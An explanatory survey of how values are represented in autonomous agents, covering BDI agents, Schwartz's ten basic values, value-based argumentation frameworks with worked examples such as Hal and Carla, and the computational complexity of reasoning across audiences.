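# Values in autonomous agents: value-based argumentation, value sensitive design and values as mental attitudes

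## What values are and where an agent can hold them

In artificial intelligence, an autonomous agent is a program that perceives its situation and chooses actions by itself in pursuit of goals. A value is an abstract, lasting standard, such as health, privacy or fairness, by which people judge situations and actions. An ordinary agent program contains goals and ways of reaching them, but nothing that represents a value. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to add values to agents so that they can weigh them when making decisions and cite them when explaining those decisions. Morgan and Wyner's *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* lists applications including legal cases, hiring, water policy and the proportionality of military operations. Care robots and automated health coaches are also applications, because they act on behalf of a particular person with their own priorities.

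### The belief-desire-intention cycle

Much of this work starts from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, which engineers adapted from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1980s theory of human practical reasoning. A BDI agent stores beliefs (what it takes to be true), desires (situations it would like to bring about) and intentions (courses of action it has committed to).

Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* (1995) makes the classic case for keeping beliefs, desires and intentions, drawing on their work building software to manage air traffic. The program needs beliefs, a stored picture it can update, because one sensor reading never reveals the whole environment. It needs desires because it has several objectives at once, and they may be incompatible. It needs intentions because the wind over an airport changes about as fast as a program can compute a landing sequence. A program that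 recalculated after every change would spend its time calculating, while one that always ran each procedure to the end would persist with plans that no longer made sense. Storing the current choice as an intention allows the agent to reconsider only when something significant happens. The designer chooses how readily the agent drops an intention: a "single-minded" agent does so when its beliefs change, and an "open-minded" one also when its desires change.

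Suppose an assistant on Ana's phone has to get her to a dentist two kilometres away by ten o'clock. Its library holds three plans: walk, take the bus, or take a taxi. Each plan has a triggering event, a precondition and a body of actions. One cycle of Rao and Georgeff's interpreter runs as follows.

1. The calendar puts the appointment in the agent's queue of events, and the agent collects the plans that match it. It is dry and a quarter past nine, so all three qualify. In heavy rain the precondition for walking would fail.
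2. The agent deliberates and selects an option, say the bus.
3. It adds the bus plan to its intentions.
4. It executes the next action, which is to tell Ana when to leave for the stop.
5. It reads any new events, such as a notice that the bus is not running.
6. It drops desires and intentions that it has fulfilled, and those that have become impossible. The bus plan goes, the desire to be at the dentist's stays, and the next turn begins with two options.

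Recent work still uses this scheme. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the same cycle with a separate function that checks new perceptions against existing beliefs. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies the cycle to agents built on generative models. The model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but the surrounding program adopts, monitors and revises them by explicit rules.

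### Why a goal does not settle how to act

The goal of being at the dentist's by ten does not determine the choice in step 2, because all three plans achieve it. Walking is better for Ana's health, the bus is cheaper than the taxi, and the taxi is the surest way to arrive on time. More facts about the traffic would not settle the choice either. Atkinson and Wyner (2013) observe in *The Value of Values* that a person may accept all the facts behind a decision and still reject the action because it does not support her values.

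In practice the programmer has usually decided already which plan the agent will prefer. Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers explain in *Declarative Preferences in Reactive BDI Agents* that the common BDI languages take the first applicable plan in the file, and the reason for the order stays in the programmer's mind. If the taxi plan comes first, Ana takes taxis. The programmer has ranked punctuality above money, and neither Ana nor the agent can find out why.

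In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues grant that a fixed order of plans usually works when an agent has one kind of task, but they doubt that it works for a companion robot with many unrelated kinds. Their example is a dieter who eats cake on his birthday and would do better to walk to get it than drive. Health matters to the choice of both food and transport, but two separately ordered lists of plans do not connect the two choices.

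A value choice can also lie in which plans an agent has, not only in the order. OASIS, the air-traffic system that Rao and Georgeff describe, was on trial at Sydney airport in 1995. An aircraft can meet its arrival time in many ways, including flying low at full speed, but the aircraft agents' plans included only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. The choice to favour fuel economy was made before any agent deliberated, so a log of the agents' decisions would show no trade-off between fuel and anything else.

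### Values and their neighbours

Writers in the field use the word "value" loosely. Morgan and Wyner found that many papers never define it, and that most of the others define values as abstract principles that guide behaviour. The differences between "value" and related terms are easier to state.

A *goal* is a condition to bring about or preserve. In *States, Goals and Values*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon imagine a customer entering a bar on a hot day who could truthfully say that they want to be happier, to slake their thirst, or to have a pint of lager. Happiness is the value, since it is nearly always worth pursuing and many things serve it. Slaking thirst is a goal, and lager is one means to it. The same goal can serve a different value in more extreme conditions, where a drink is needed for survival. Atkinson and Bench-Capon sort goals by comparing the present state with a target state.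 An agent may want to make something true (achievement), make it false (remedy), keep it true (maintenance) or keep it false (avoidance). Ana's goal lapses when she reaches the waiting room, but her concern for her health continues.

A *desire*, in the BDI sense, also concerns a particular state of affairs, and an agent's desires may conflict with one another. Agiollo and Omicini group goals, preferences and values together as desires. This is convenient for a survey of architectures, but it blurs a useful difference between desires and values. If someone wants to visit New Orleans but not live there, the desire ends on arrival, while the value that made the trip attractive persists and may next make going home attractive. Recent formal work on BDI still doesn't give values a separate category. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo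 and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 questions that a formal description of an agent's mind should answer, and none of them is about values.

A *norm* is a rule that requires, permits or forbids specific actions in given circumstances, such as a ban on eating on the bus, whereas a value applies across situations. Cranefield and colleagues point out that people often choose their norms and goals based on their values. A value can therefore influence a decision that nobody consciously based on it. Morgan and Wyner add that an agent may sometimes need to break a norm, since norm designers cannot anticipate every case.

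A *preference* ranks one option above another, such as the bus above a taxi. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents that run on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), distinguishes preferences from values by how much interpretation an instruction needs. "Choose the vegan option" maps directly to an action on the page, whereas several different actions could honour an appeal to universalism.

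*Utility* is a number assigned to an outcome so that an agent can choose the outcome with the highest number. Values can go into the calculation, but they can't be identified from the total. If the bus scores seven and the taxi five, the scores don't show whether the bus won on cost or on emissions. Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues also warn that translating people's preferences into utilities is itself hard. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) object that a fixed utility function doesn't capture how people compromise a value in the short term and later return to it.

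### Schwartz's ten values

Researchers on agents most often take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. ("Goal" has a broader meaning here than in agent research.) He gives values five features: they are beliefs inseparable from emotion, they motivate, they transcend specific actions and situations, they serve as standards for choosing and evaluating, and each person ranks them by importance. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) lists a sixth, which is that almost any action bears on several values, so their relative importance guides what people do. Morgan and Wyner remark that the link with emotion does not help a reasoning program. Most formal systems borrow the ranking by importance.

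Schwartz derives ten basic values from the needs of individuals as organisms, the requirements of social interaction and the survival needs of groups. The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the last row is adjacent to the first.

| Value | What it aims at | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
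| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success through competence, by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break expectations | Conservation |
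| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is often in contact with | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The further apart two values lie on the circle, the less alike and more antagonistic their motives are. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. For example, seeking success for oneself (achievement) tends to obstruct helping others (benevolence), but it is compatible with seeking power. The opposition holds for single acts, but people do pursue opposed values at different times and in different settings.

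Schwartz reports support for this structure in samples from 67 nations. Individuals differ widely in how they rank the values, but the pattern of oppositions stays the same. The evidence that the list is complete is weaker. Researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought it lacked, and the analysis found no further basic value, though Schwartz concedes that no test could be definitive. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same continuum into 19 values instead of ten.

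Programmers who adopt Schwartz's theory face a difficulty, because he says that values rarely enter awareness in everyday decisions, and do so mainly when an action would serve one cherished value and harm another. An agent that consults its values at every step is therefore not copying human psychology. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts this, but argues that value-aligned agents need explicit, computable values even if that requires some simplification.

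The other difficulty is that values are abstract. Tzeng and Dignum describe a factory that pollutes a region and also brings it jobs. One person defends the factory as good for the community, another opposes it as bad for the community, and both appeal to self-transcendence. Before a program can apply such a value, it needs a *grounding*, a specification of what the value means in one domain. Groundings are easier to find for some values than for others, and this affects which values get studied. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* kept only values that have observable cues on a web page. It gives universalism, frugality and innovation as examples, and only universalism is among Schwartz's ten. According to Morgan and Wyner, many papers use only part of Schwartz's set, which may weaken the theory, since the relations among the values are half of it. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026),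 a test of the values that LLM agents display, keeps the relations by turning them into conflicts between pairs of values that an agent meets while carrying out a task.

### How researchers have represented values

Morgan and Wyner's systematic review gives the best overview of what researchers have built. They searched three databases (Web of Science, ScienceDirect and Scopus) for open-access computer science papers in English from 2000 onwards, and kept 37 of the 361 results. They added 20 papers from two specialist workshops, for a total of 57. For each paper, they answered nine questions, including how it defines a value and how it links values to goals.

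Their main division is between implicit and explicit representation. In an implicit system the behaviour reflects a value that appears nowhere in the program. One of their examples is a program that allocates school places. Its designers wanted educational equality, but its rules mention only matters such as whether a pupil has a disability or has passed a grade threshold. An explicit system contains something that stands for the value itself. Morgan and Wyner's classification breaks down like this:

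| Representation | Papers | What the program contains |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 4 | Rules or behaviour that serve the value without naming it |
| State or object | 36 | A set of named values, often with a ranking |
| Function | 12 | A rule that takes a state or action and returns a number |
| Number | 4 | A weight or score for the value |

Three papers appear in two rows, so the table covers 53 of the 57 papers. The count of four implicit systems does not show how common such systems are in AI generally, because the search required the phrase "value-based reasoning" or "value-based argumentation" and the review deals with systems that designers specify from the top down. Tzeng and Dignum use "implicit" mainly for systems that learn patterns from data, a much larger group that this search would mostly miss. The search terms probably also partly explain the large share of named objects,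 because value-based argumentation works with named, ranked values.

Most of the papers Morgan and Wyner review treat a goal as a state of affairs that the agent wishes to bring about, but they object that it is often unclear whether the agent represents that state at all. They cite a puzzle in which a farmer must ferry seeds, a chicken and a dog across a river. At each crossing, the program picks the move that best promotes values such as making progress and keeping the animals happy. It can therefore get everything across without representing that outcome as a target. An agent with an explicit goal could accept a poor move now for a better result later, while one that only follows its values step by step may reach a good state just because its design happens to lead there. Morgan and Wyner find some recent attempts to classify goals by the values they promote, and ask for more work on how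 goals and values are connected, including the difference between short-term and long-term goals.

### Places for a value

Representations also differ in where they hold the value, and Ana's assistant could hold one in at least six places. The earliest is the design process. Value sensitive design is a method for turning the values of everyone affected into requirements. Developers using it might decide that the program never stores Ana's location, and the finished code would then protect her privacy without containing anything called "privacy". A value can also belong to an argument. "Take the bus, because it saves money" promotes thrift. Under the scheme Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe in *Value-based Argumentation*, an objection to this argument fails if the audience prefers thrift to the value behind the objection.

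Other researchers attach values to the agent's model of the world or to its repertoire. *States, Goals and Values* builds on transition systems in which each move from one state to another carries a plus, a minus or an equals sign for every value, so Ana's walk might earn a plus for health. Cranefield and colleagues mark each plan with the amount by which it raises or lowers a value. A numerical function can instead compute how far a state or an action serves the value.

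The last place an agent can hold values is its own mind. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, extended the BDI architecture with value functions, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon later proposed replacing desires with values. Another option is to keep desires and add values as a separate attitude. The assistant would then believe that the morning is dry, desire that Ana be at the dentist's by ten, and value her health. A change in the weather would alter its belief about the morning without changing the value it places on Ana's health.

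## How a value decides whether an argument defeats another

Value-based argumentation is a formal method that links each argument to a value. An audience's ranking of those values determines which arguments defeat others. Bench-Capon introduces the method in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) with the example of two people who agree about the effects of a tax rise but disagree about whether to have one. One supports it because it would promote equality, and the other opposes it because low taxes reward enterprise.

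### Audiences and direction of fit

The term "audience" comes from Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher of law. Perelman noticed that both sides in a lawsuit may have sound arguments that appeal to different values. The judge then decides between them by looking to the values that the legislature meant to protect. Whether an argument persuades therefore depends partly on who hears it. In Bench-Capon's formal version, an audience is a party identified by how it ranks the values, so two people with the same ranking are one audience, and a person who changes their ranking becomes a different audience.

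Atkinson and Bench-Capon also draw on the philosopher John Searle's notion of direction of fit. A belief has to fit the world. There is only one actual world, so a question about the present or the past has a right answer regardless of what anyone wants. When people act, they try to make the world fit their desires. Many futures are possible, and people who reason perfectly from the same information may want different ones, so disagreement about what to do does not prove that somebody has reasoned badly. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of the US Supreme Court, which split five to four in almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018.

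### Dung's framework

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to study conflicts among arguments without looking inside them. An argumentation framework is a pair (*AR*, *attacks*), where *AR* is a finite set of arguments and *attacks* is a set of ordered pairs of arguments. The pair (A, B) means that A attacks B. One can draw the framework as a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack. Four definitions then pick out the sets of arguments that a reasonable person could accept together:

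- A set is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.

If A attacks B and B attacks C, the only preferred extension is {A, C}, because A defends C. If A and B attack each other, there are two preferred extensions, {A} and {B}. If three arguments attack one another in a circle, the only preferred extension is the empty set.

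This leaves open how Ana should travel to the dentist. Her assistant has an argument for each of three options: walking for her health, taking the bus to save money, and taking a taxi to be sure of arriving on time. She can travel in only one way, so each argument attacks the other two, and there are three preferred extensions, each containing one argument. A *credulous* reasoner accepts whatever appears in at least one preferred extension, so it accepts all three arguments. A *sceptical* reasoner accepts only what appears in every preferred extension, so it accepts none.

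### Adding values to the framework

Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation framework has five parts, (*AR*, *attacks*, *V*, *val*, *P*). The first two come from Dung's framework, except that no argument may attack itself. *V* is a non-empty set of values, and *val* is a function that gives each argument the one value from *V* that accepting the argument would promote or defend. *P* is the set of audiences, each with its own ranking of *V*.

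Bench-Capon then separates attack from defeat. For an audience *a*,

A defeats B if and only if A attacks B and *a* does not prefer *val*(B) to *val*(A).

An attack fails only when the audience prefers the attacked argument's value over the attacker's. It succeeds if both arguments have the same value or if the audience has not ranked the two values. The definitions of defence, admissible set and preferred extension stay the same, except that "defeats" replaces "attacks". A preferred extension for an audience can therefore contain both an argument and its attacker if the attack fails. If there is only one value, every attack succeeds and the framework is the same as Dung's.

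Suppose Ana ranks thrift first, health second and punctuality third. The attacks on the bus argument fail, and the bus argument defeats the other two. Her only preferred extension is {bus}, and the assistant can tell her that it recommends the bus because she ranks thrift highest.

### Computing an audience's position

Once a program knows the audience's ranking, it can find the preferred extension as follows.

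1. Delete every attack that fails for this audience.
2. Accept every argument that now has no attacker.
3. Set the accepted arguments aside, and discard every argument that they defeat.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on what remains, until there is nothing left to accept.

This procedure provably gives exactly one non-empty preferred extension if the audience ranks all the values strictly and no cycle of attacks runs entirely through arguments with the same value.

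1. Take any cycle of attacks. Its arguments have at least two different values between them. Call the lowest-ranked of these values *v*.
2. Somewhere in the cycle, an argument with value *v* attacks an argument with another value. The audience prefers that other value, so the attack fails. Deleting it breaks the cycle.
3. The same holds for every cycle, so the successful attacks form no cycles.
4. A finite graph without cycles has at least one argument with no attacker. Otherwise one could step back from an argument to its attacker, then to the attacker's attacker, and so on for ever. With finitely many arguments, that walk would eventually return to one it had already visited, which would make a cycle. The procedure therefore accepts something in its first round.
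5. Every preferred extension contains these first arguments. Nothing defeats them, so no set can defend an argument that they defeat. One can therefore add them to any admissible set without causing a conflict, and a preferred extension already contains everything that one could add in this way.
6. Removing arguments cannot create a cycle, so the same reasoning applies to every later round. The procedure never has to choose between alternatives, and it ends with every argument either accepted or defeated.

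If Ana ranks both thrift and health above punctuality but has not decided between them, the arguments for walking and for the bus defeat each other, and she is back to two preferred extensions. In *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) call an audience that has ranked every pair of values a "specific audience". Bench-Capon regards cycles within a single value as a sign of faulty reasoning. He likens an odd cycle to a paradox and considers an even one a dilemma, which people should resolve before they build practical arguments on it.

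### Hal and Carla

Bench-Capon's main example is a case that the legal scholars Jules Coleman and George Christie had discussed. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he collapses, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out, and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation? The full debate has six arguments before any facts about Carla's supplies are added.

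| Argument | Claim | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hal was justified, because people may use others' property to save their own lives | Life | E |
| B | It is wrong to infringe someone's property rights | Property | A |
| C | If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights, and her life is not in danger | Property | B, F |
| D | If Hal is too poor to pay, he may still take the insulin, because no one should die of poverty | Life | C |
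| E | Poverty is no defence for theft | Property | D |
| F | Hal is endangering Carla's life | Life | A |

Bench-Capon adds the arguments gradually. With only A, B and C, nothing attacks C, and C defeats B because both concern property. That leaves A without a successful attacker. The result is {A, C} under both rankings, so Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it. This appears to be Coleman's view.

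Christie doesn't want to insist on payment, so he introduces D. For an audience that ranks life above property, D defeats C. B then survives, but its attack on A fails, and the result is {A, B, D}. For an audience that ranks property above life, D's attack on C fails and C still defeats B, so the result is {A, C, D}. Both audiences accept that Hal was justified but differ over whether he must pay compensation. Without values, D would defeat C and B would then defeat A, so an argument meant to excuse Hal from paying would lead to the conclusion that he was wrong to take the insulin at all.

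With E and F added, the three attacks by property arguments on life arguments fail for the audience that ranks life first: B on A, E on D, and C on F. In the first round the procedure accepts D and F, which have no successful attackers. D defeats C and F defeats A, which leaves B and E without attackers, so the procedure accepts them in the second round. The result is {B, D, E, F}, and Hal was not justified.

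For the audience that ranks property first, D's attack on C and A's attack on E fail, so C and E are accepted in the first round. C defeats B and F, and E defeats D, so A is accepted in the second round, giving {A, C, E}. Argument A, which appeals to life, now succeeds only with the audience that ranks life lower, because F also appeals to life and only C, which appeals to property, can remove F.

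### Arguments that every audience accepts

An argument is *objectively acceptable* if it is in the preferred extension of every audience, and *subjectively acceptable* if it is in the preferred extension of at least one. Writers usually reserve "subjectively acceptable" for arguments that some audiences accept and others reject. An argument that no audience accepts is *indefensible*. Before E and F are added, A and D are objectively acceptable, while B and C are subjectively acceptable. With all six arguments, only E is objectively acceptable.

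An argument may be objectively acceptable even though it has attackers. Suppose X attacks Y, Y attacks Z and Z attacks X, where X appeals to health and the other two to thrift. If the audience prefers health, Z's attack on X fails. If it prefers thrift, X's attack on Y fails, so Y defeats Z and X is safe. Dung's framework accepts none of the three, but once values are considered, both possible audiences must accept X. Bench-Capon sees this as the method's main attraction, because two people can be rationally bound to agree on a conclusion while still disagreeing about what matters most.

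The method needs a special rule for facts. Suppose Hal checks the fridge and sees that Carla has plenty of insulin (argument G). G attacks F, the claim that he is endangering her life. An audience that ranked life above fact could keep F just because it cares more about life. Bench-Capon calls this wishful thinking, and it would also violate Searle's direction of fit. Bench-Capon therefore treats fact as a value that every audience ranks highest, so G defeats F for everyone. The audience that puts life next accepts {A, B, D, G}, and the audience that puts property next accepts {A, C, E, G}. Both accept A, so A is once more objectively acceptable.

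Facts may be disputed. If H is the claim that Carla does not have enough insulin, then G and H attack each other. Both have the value "fact", so they form a cycle within a single value and the uniqueness proof no longer applies.

| Ranking after fact | If G holds | If H holds |
|---|---|---|
| Life above property | A, B, D, G | B, D, E, F, H |
| Property above life | A, C, E, G | A, C, E, H |

(Bench-Capon's own list omits E from the top-right set, but the defeat rule accepts E because F defeats A, E's only attacker.) A appears in three of the four sets. Someone who wants to reject A can do so by ranking life above property and believing H, so the defender of A has to settle the facts before relying on values.

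"Objectively" also means relative to the arguments the modeller has entered. A year earlier, Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* modelled the same story with six somewhat different arguments, including one that nobody should save their own life by endangering someone else's. In that model, both audiences reject the claim that Hal was justified, and both require him to replace the insulin. The story and the two values are the same, so the difference comes from the modeller's choice of arguments and attacks, which the method does not check.

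### The cost of considering every audience

For a single known audience, the computation is easy. The program checks each attack once to see if it fails, and the rest of the procedure takes time proportional to the number of attacks. This improves on Dung's framework, where deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension is NP-complete.

The problem becomes hard again when the ranking is unknown. In *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* (2004), Dunne and Bench-Capon studied whether at least one audience accepts a given argument and whether every audience does. The first question is NP-complete. A program can quickly check whether a proposed ranking works, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The second is coNP-complete, so a program can quickly check that an argument fails under a given ranking, but proving that no such ranking exists may take very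 long.

The obvious method is to try every ranking. Two values have two strict rankings, three have six, and the ten in Schwartz's original list have 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800. Schwartz's later list of 19 values has about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

One can often avoid this by working backwards from the argument in question. Kim and colleagues give the example of a city development with two arguments about sustainability (*a* and *b*), two about the economy (*c* and *d*) and two about traffic (*e* and *f*). The attacks are *b* on *a*, *d* on *b*, *c* on *d*, *f* on *c*, and *a* on both *d* and *e*. The search for an audience that accepts *a* starts with its only attacker, *b*. The two have the same value, so the attack always succeeds unless something defeats *b*. Only *d* can, and only if the audience ranks the economy above sustainability. But *c* has the same value as *d*, so something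 must defeat *c* too. Only *f* can, and only if the audience ranks traffic above the economy. Nothing attacks *f*, so an audience that ranks traffic first, the economy second and sustainability third accepts *a*. The same search shows that every audience accepts *e*. Its only attacker is *a*, which is accepted only when traffic ranks first, and in that case its attack on *e* fails.

The search was easy here because each step had only one possible continuation. In larger frameworks it branches. A tree-shaped graph makes the main questions easy for Dung's framework, but they can remain hard for value-based frameworks, because ranking one pair of values settles every attack between arguments with those values, wherever they are in the graph. Arguments that share a value are therefore linked even if no attack connects them. Kim and colleagues represent these links in what they call the extended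 graph, which joins two arguments if one attacks the other or if they have the same value. The results they prove or report include the following.

| Restriction on the framework | Deciding acceptance across all audiences |
|---|---|
| One argument per value | Trivial: some audience accepts each argument, and all audiences accept exactly the unattacked ones |
| At most two per value, and the arguments divide into two conflict-free groups | Polynomial time |
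| At most two per value, and only one attack between arguments with the same value | Still hard |
| At most three per value, and the attack graph is a tree | Still hard |
| Extended graph close to a tree (bounded treewidth) | Linear time |

The result in the third row refuted a conjecture by Paul Dunne, who had expected that allowing only two arguments per value would make the problem easy. In *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation*, Dunne instead looked at which values conflict with which, and found a large class of easy cases.

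These results concern the worst case. Nofal, Dunne and Atkinson, in *Towards Average-Case Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation* (2012), tested an algorithm that traces attackers back from an argument and ranks values only when it needs to. On 428 random frameworks with nine values, it examined an average of 5.9 value orders, while the exhaustive method examined all 362,880. The average time fell from about 46 seconds to a tenth of a second. On frameworks with 30 arguments and 15 values, the algorithm needed 83 orders on average, and this number may still grow exponentially. The frameworks were small and random, so the experiment is only a rough guide to real debates. Bench-Capon expects real debates to be easier, because many come down to two values and participants tend to reveal their rankings as they talk. An assistant that serves only Ana needs only her ranking, if it can find out what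 it is.

### When an argument has more than one value

Taking the bus may save Ana money and also reduce emissions. Bench-Capon's function *val* allows an argument only one value, so the modeller must either choose one or split the argument in two. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme for arguments about action produces a separate argument for each value. But if Ana ranks punctuality above both thrift and the environment, the taxi argument defeats each bus argument separately, and the two lesser values can never jointly outweigh the greater one.

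Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, let an argument promote several values or none. They first show that the original defeat rule then fails, because it compares only one value from each argument. Suppose A promotes red, B promotes both red and blue, the two attack each other, and the audience prefers red to blue. The rule does not determine whether B is A's equal because it also promotes red, stronger because it promotes an extra value, or weaker because blue is inferior.

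One approach is to treat a preference between values as a comparison of two groups of arguments. "Education matters more than enjoyment" might mean that every argument based on education outranks every argument based on enjoyment, or only that the best outranks the best, or only that the worst outranks the worst. An algorithm uses such statements to rank all the arguments. An attack then succeeds unless the attacked argument ranks strictly higher than its attacker.

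In the running example, someone is deciding whether to watch a football final on the night before an exam. They prefer health to short-term pleasure, education to enjoyment, and social life to being alone. Each preference compares the best arguments for the two values. The algorithm ranks every argument as high as these preferences allow, which puts the need to study in the top rank. The two arguments for watching are that Barcelona has not been in the final for six years and that friends will want to discuss the match. Both are in the middle rank because they appeal to enjoyment. The exam argument defeats them both, so the argument that television is unhealthy is accepted too.

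Which arguments are accepted depends partly on how the algorithm ranks arguments that the stated preferences do not cover. Suppose A, B and C each promote a different value, B and C attack each other, and the audience has said only that it prefers A's value to B's. An "optimistic" algorithm ranks C as high as possible, level with A, so C defeats B and the accepted set is {A, C}. A "pessimistic" algorithm ranks C as low as possible, level with B, so B and C defeat each other and only A is accepted. Kaci and van der Torre also work with a single audience, and so give up the notions of objective and subjective acceptance. An assistant that serves one person has little need for those notions, but a mediator between two people would need them.

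Recent work has found another limit on what a ranking of values can express. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *From Contexts to Values*, consider attacks whose success depends on circumstances. For example, a safety argument may defeat a cost argument during an incident but not during routine planning. Could one explain every such change by giving each argument a fixed value and letting the ranking vary with the context? They prove that this works exactly when one can sort the arguments into groups, one for each value, that meet four conditions:

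- Attacks within a group succeed in every context.
- In any given context, all attacks from one group on another succeed together or fail together.
- When two groups attack each other, exactly one side succeeds in each context.
- The preferences that these outcomes imply do not run in a circle within any context.

A small example fails the test. Suppose *x* attacks *y*, *y* attacks *z* and *z* attacks *x*. In one context all three attacks succeed, and in another only the attack on *y* fails. By the reasoning in the uniqueness proof, a cycle with more than one value always contains a failed attack. Since no attack fails in the first context, all three arguments must have the same value. But attacks between arguments with the same value cannot fail, and the attack on *y* fails in the second context.

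Sadowski and Chudziak also measured how often random frameworks pass. The share was 54.9% with three arguments and one context, and 0.003% with five arguments and two contexts. They caution that they drew attacks and outcomes uniformly at random, whereas real debates are more orderly. *Choosing the Lens* (2026) contains a related case with four arguments. Arguments *a* and *b* attack each other, both attack *t*, and *d* attacks *b*. Choosing which perspectives count as relevant can make {*d*, *t*} the only preferred extension. No assignment of values can do this, because under any assignment every audience has a preferred extension that contains *a* or *b*.

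### Persuasion and deliberation

According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, when the people in a discussion rank values differently, the kind of dialogue determines whose ranking should decide. In persuasion, it is the ranking of the person to be persuaded, because people accept an argument only if it survives under their own ranking. The reasons that convinced the persuader may therefore fail to convince the other person. If Ana's brother wants her to walk because he values health, but she ranks thrift first, he would do better to point out that walking is free. He may have to find out her ranking first, and if no argument works under it, he has to try to change it before he can persuade her.

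A dialogue can also produce a ranking of values. Kim and colleagues show that, when each value has at most two arguments, the backward search in the city example is equivalent to a game between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent asserts *a*, and the opponent replies with *b*. The proponent answers with *d*, which commits it to ranking the economy above sustainability. The opponent then replies with *c*, and the proponent's answer *f* adds a commitment to rank traffic above the economy. The opponent has no move left, so the proponent wins with a ranking that nobody had stated at the start. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2005) describe a more general dialogue from which preferences over values emerge, and give soundness and completeness results for it.

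In deliberation, no participant's ranking has priority. Neighbours planning a shared garden, for instance, must find a ranking they can all accept and then choose the plan it supports. Objectively acceptable arguments are useful in both kinds of dialogue because they succeed without any discussion of rankings. If there are too few of these arguments to settle the matter, knowing how much the participants disagree may help. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) defines degrees of agreement among agents with different value preferences and studies how much the degree can change as new arguments enter. The different rankings may also represent competing perspectives within a single agent.

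### Weighing facts instead of ranking values

A ranking of values does not reflect how much is at stake. An audience that prefers life to property does so whether the threat to life is grave or slight. In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) assign numbers to the facts of the situation instead of ranking ethical principles in advance.

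In their example, a care robot brings medication to a patient who refuses it. The robot has two principles, to respect autonomy and to act beneficently, and treats both as assumptions that other arguments can attack. Beneficence and the risk of harm support giving the medication, while autonomy and the refusal support withholding it. Each action violates the other principle, so the two arguments attack each other. The risk has a weight of 7 and the refusal a weight of 9. In the version that Baldi and colleagues implemented, a conclusion takes the weight of the weakest fact behind it, so giving the medication has a weight of 7 and withholding it has a weight of 9. Both attacks have a weight of 7 because each depends on both facts.

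The user then sets an "inconsistency budget", the weight of the heaviest attack that the program may ignore. A budget of zero gives two solutions, one for each principle, and a budget of 7 or more adds a third, which keeps both principles and supports both actions. Baldi and colleagues read the weights of 9 and 7 as slightly favoring withholding the medication, a recommendation that a human may overrule.

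That recommendation assumes that a patient's reluctance and a medical risk can be measured on the same scale, and the example gives no reason to think that a 9 for one exceeds a 7 for the other. The patient in the example also has reduced mental capacity. This raises the estimated risk but does not reduce the weight of the refusal, although many people would say that a refusal counts for less if the patient cannot understand the choice.

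### Comparing the reasons of several people

A household robot has to consider several people at once. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) builds on the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an action is permissible if it can be justified by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. An objection is legitimate only if an affected person raises it on their own behalf and anyone in the same position could raise it, and different people's objections are not added together.

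One way to respect everyone is to build a separate framework for each person and accept only the arguments that appear in all the results. Wallner, Wyner and Zurek proposed a rule of this kind in 2024. It resembles objective acceptability, but it covers only the people involved instead of every possible audience, and each person's values also determine which premises they will consider. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues find it "too conservative" for moral decisions. They give the example of a driverless car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its bodywork. The pedestrian has a very strong reason for swerving and the owner has a weak one against it, yet the arguments common to both may support neither action.

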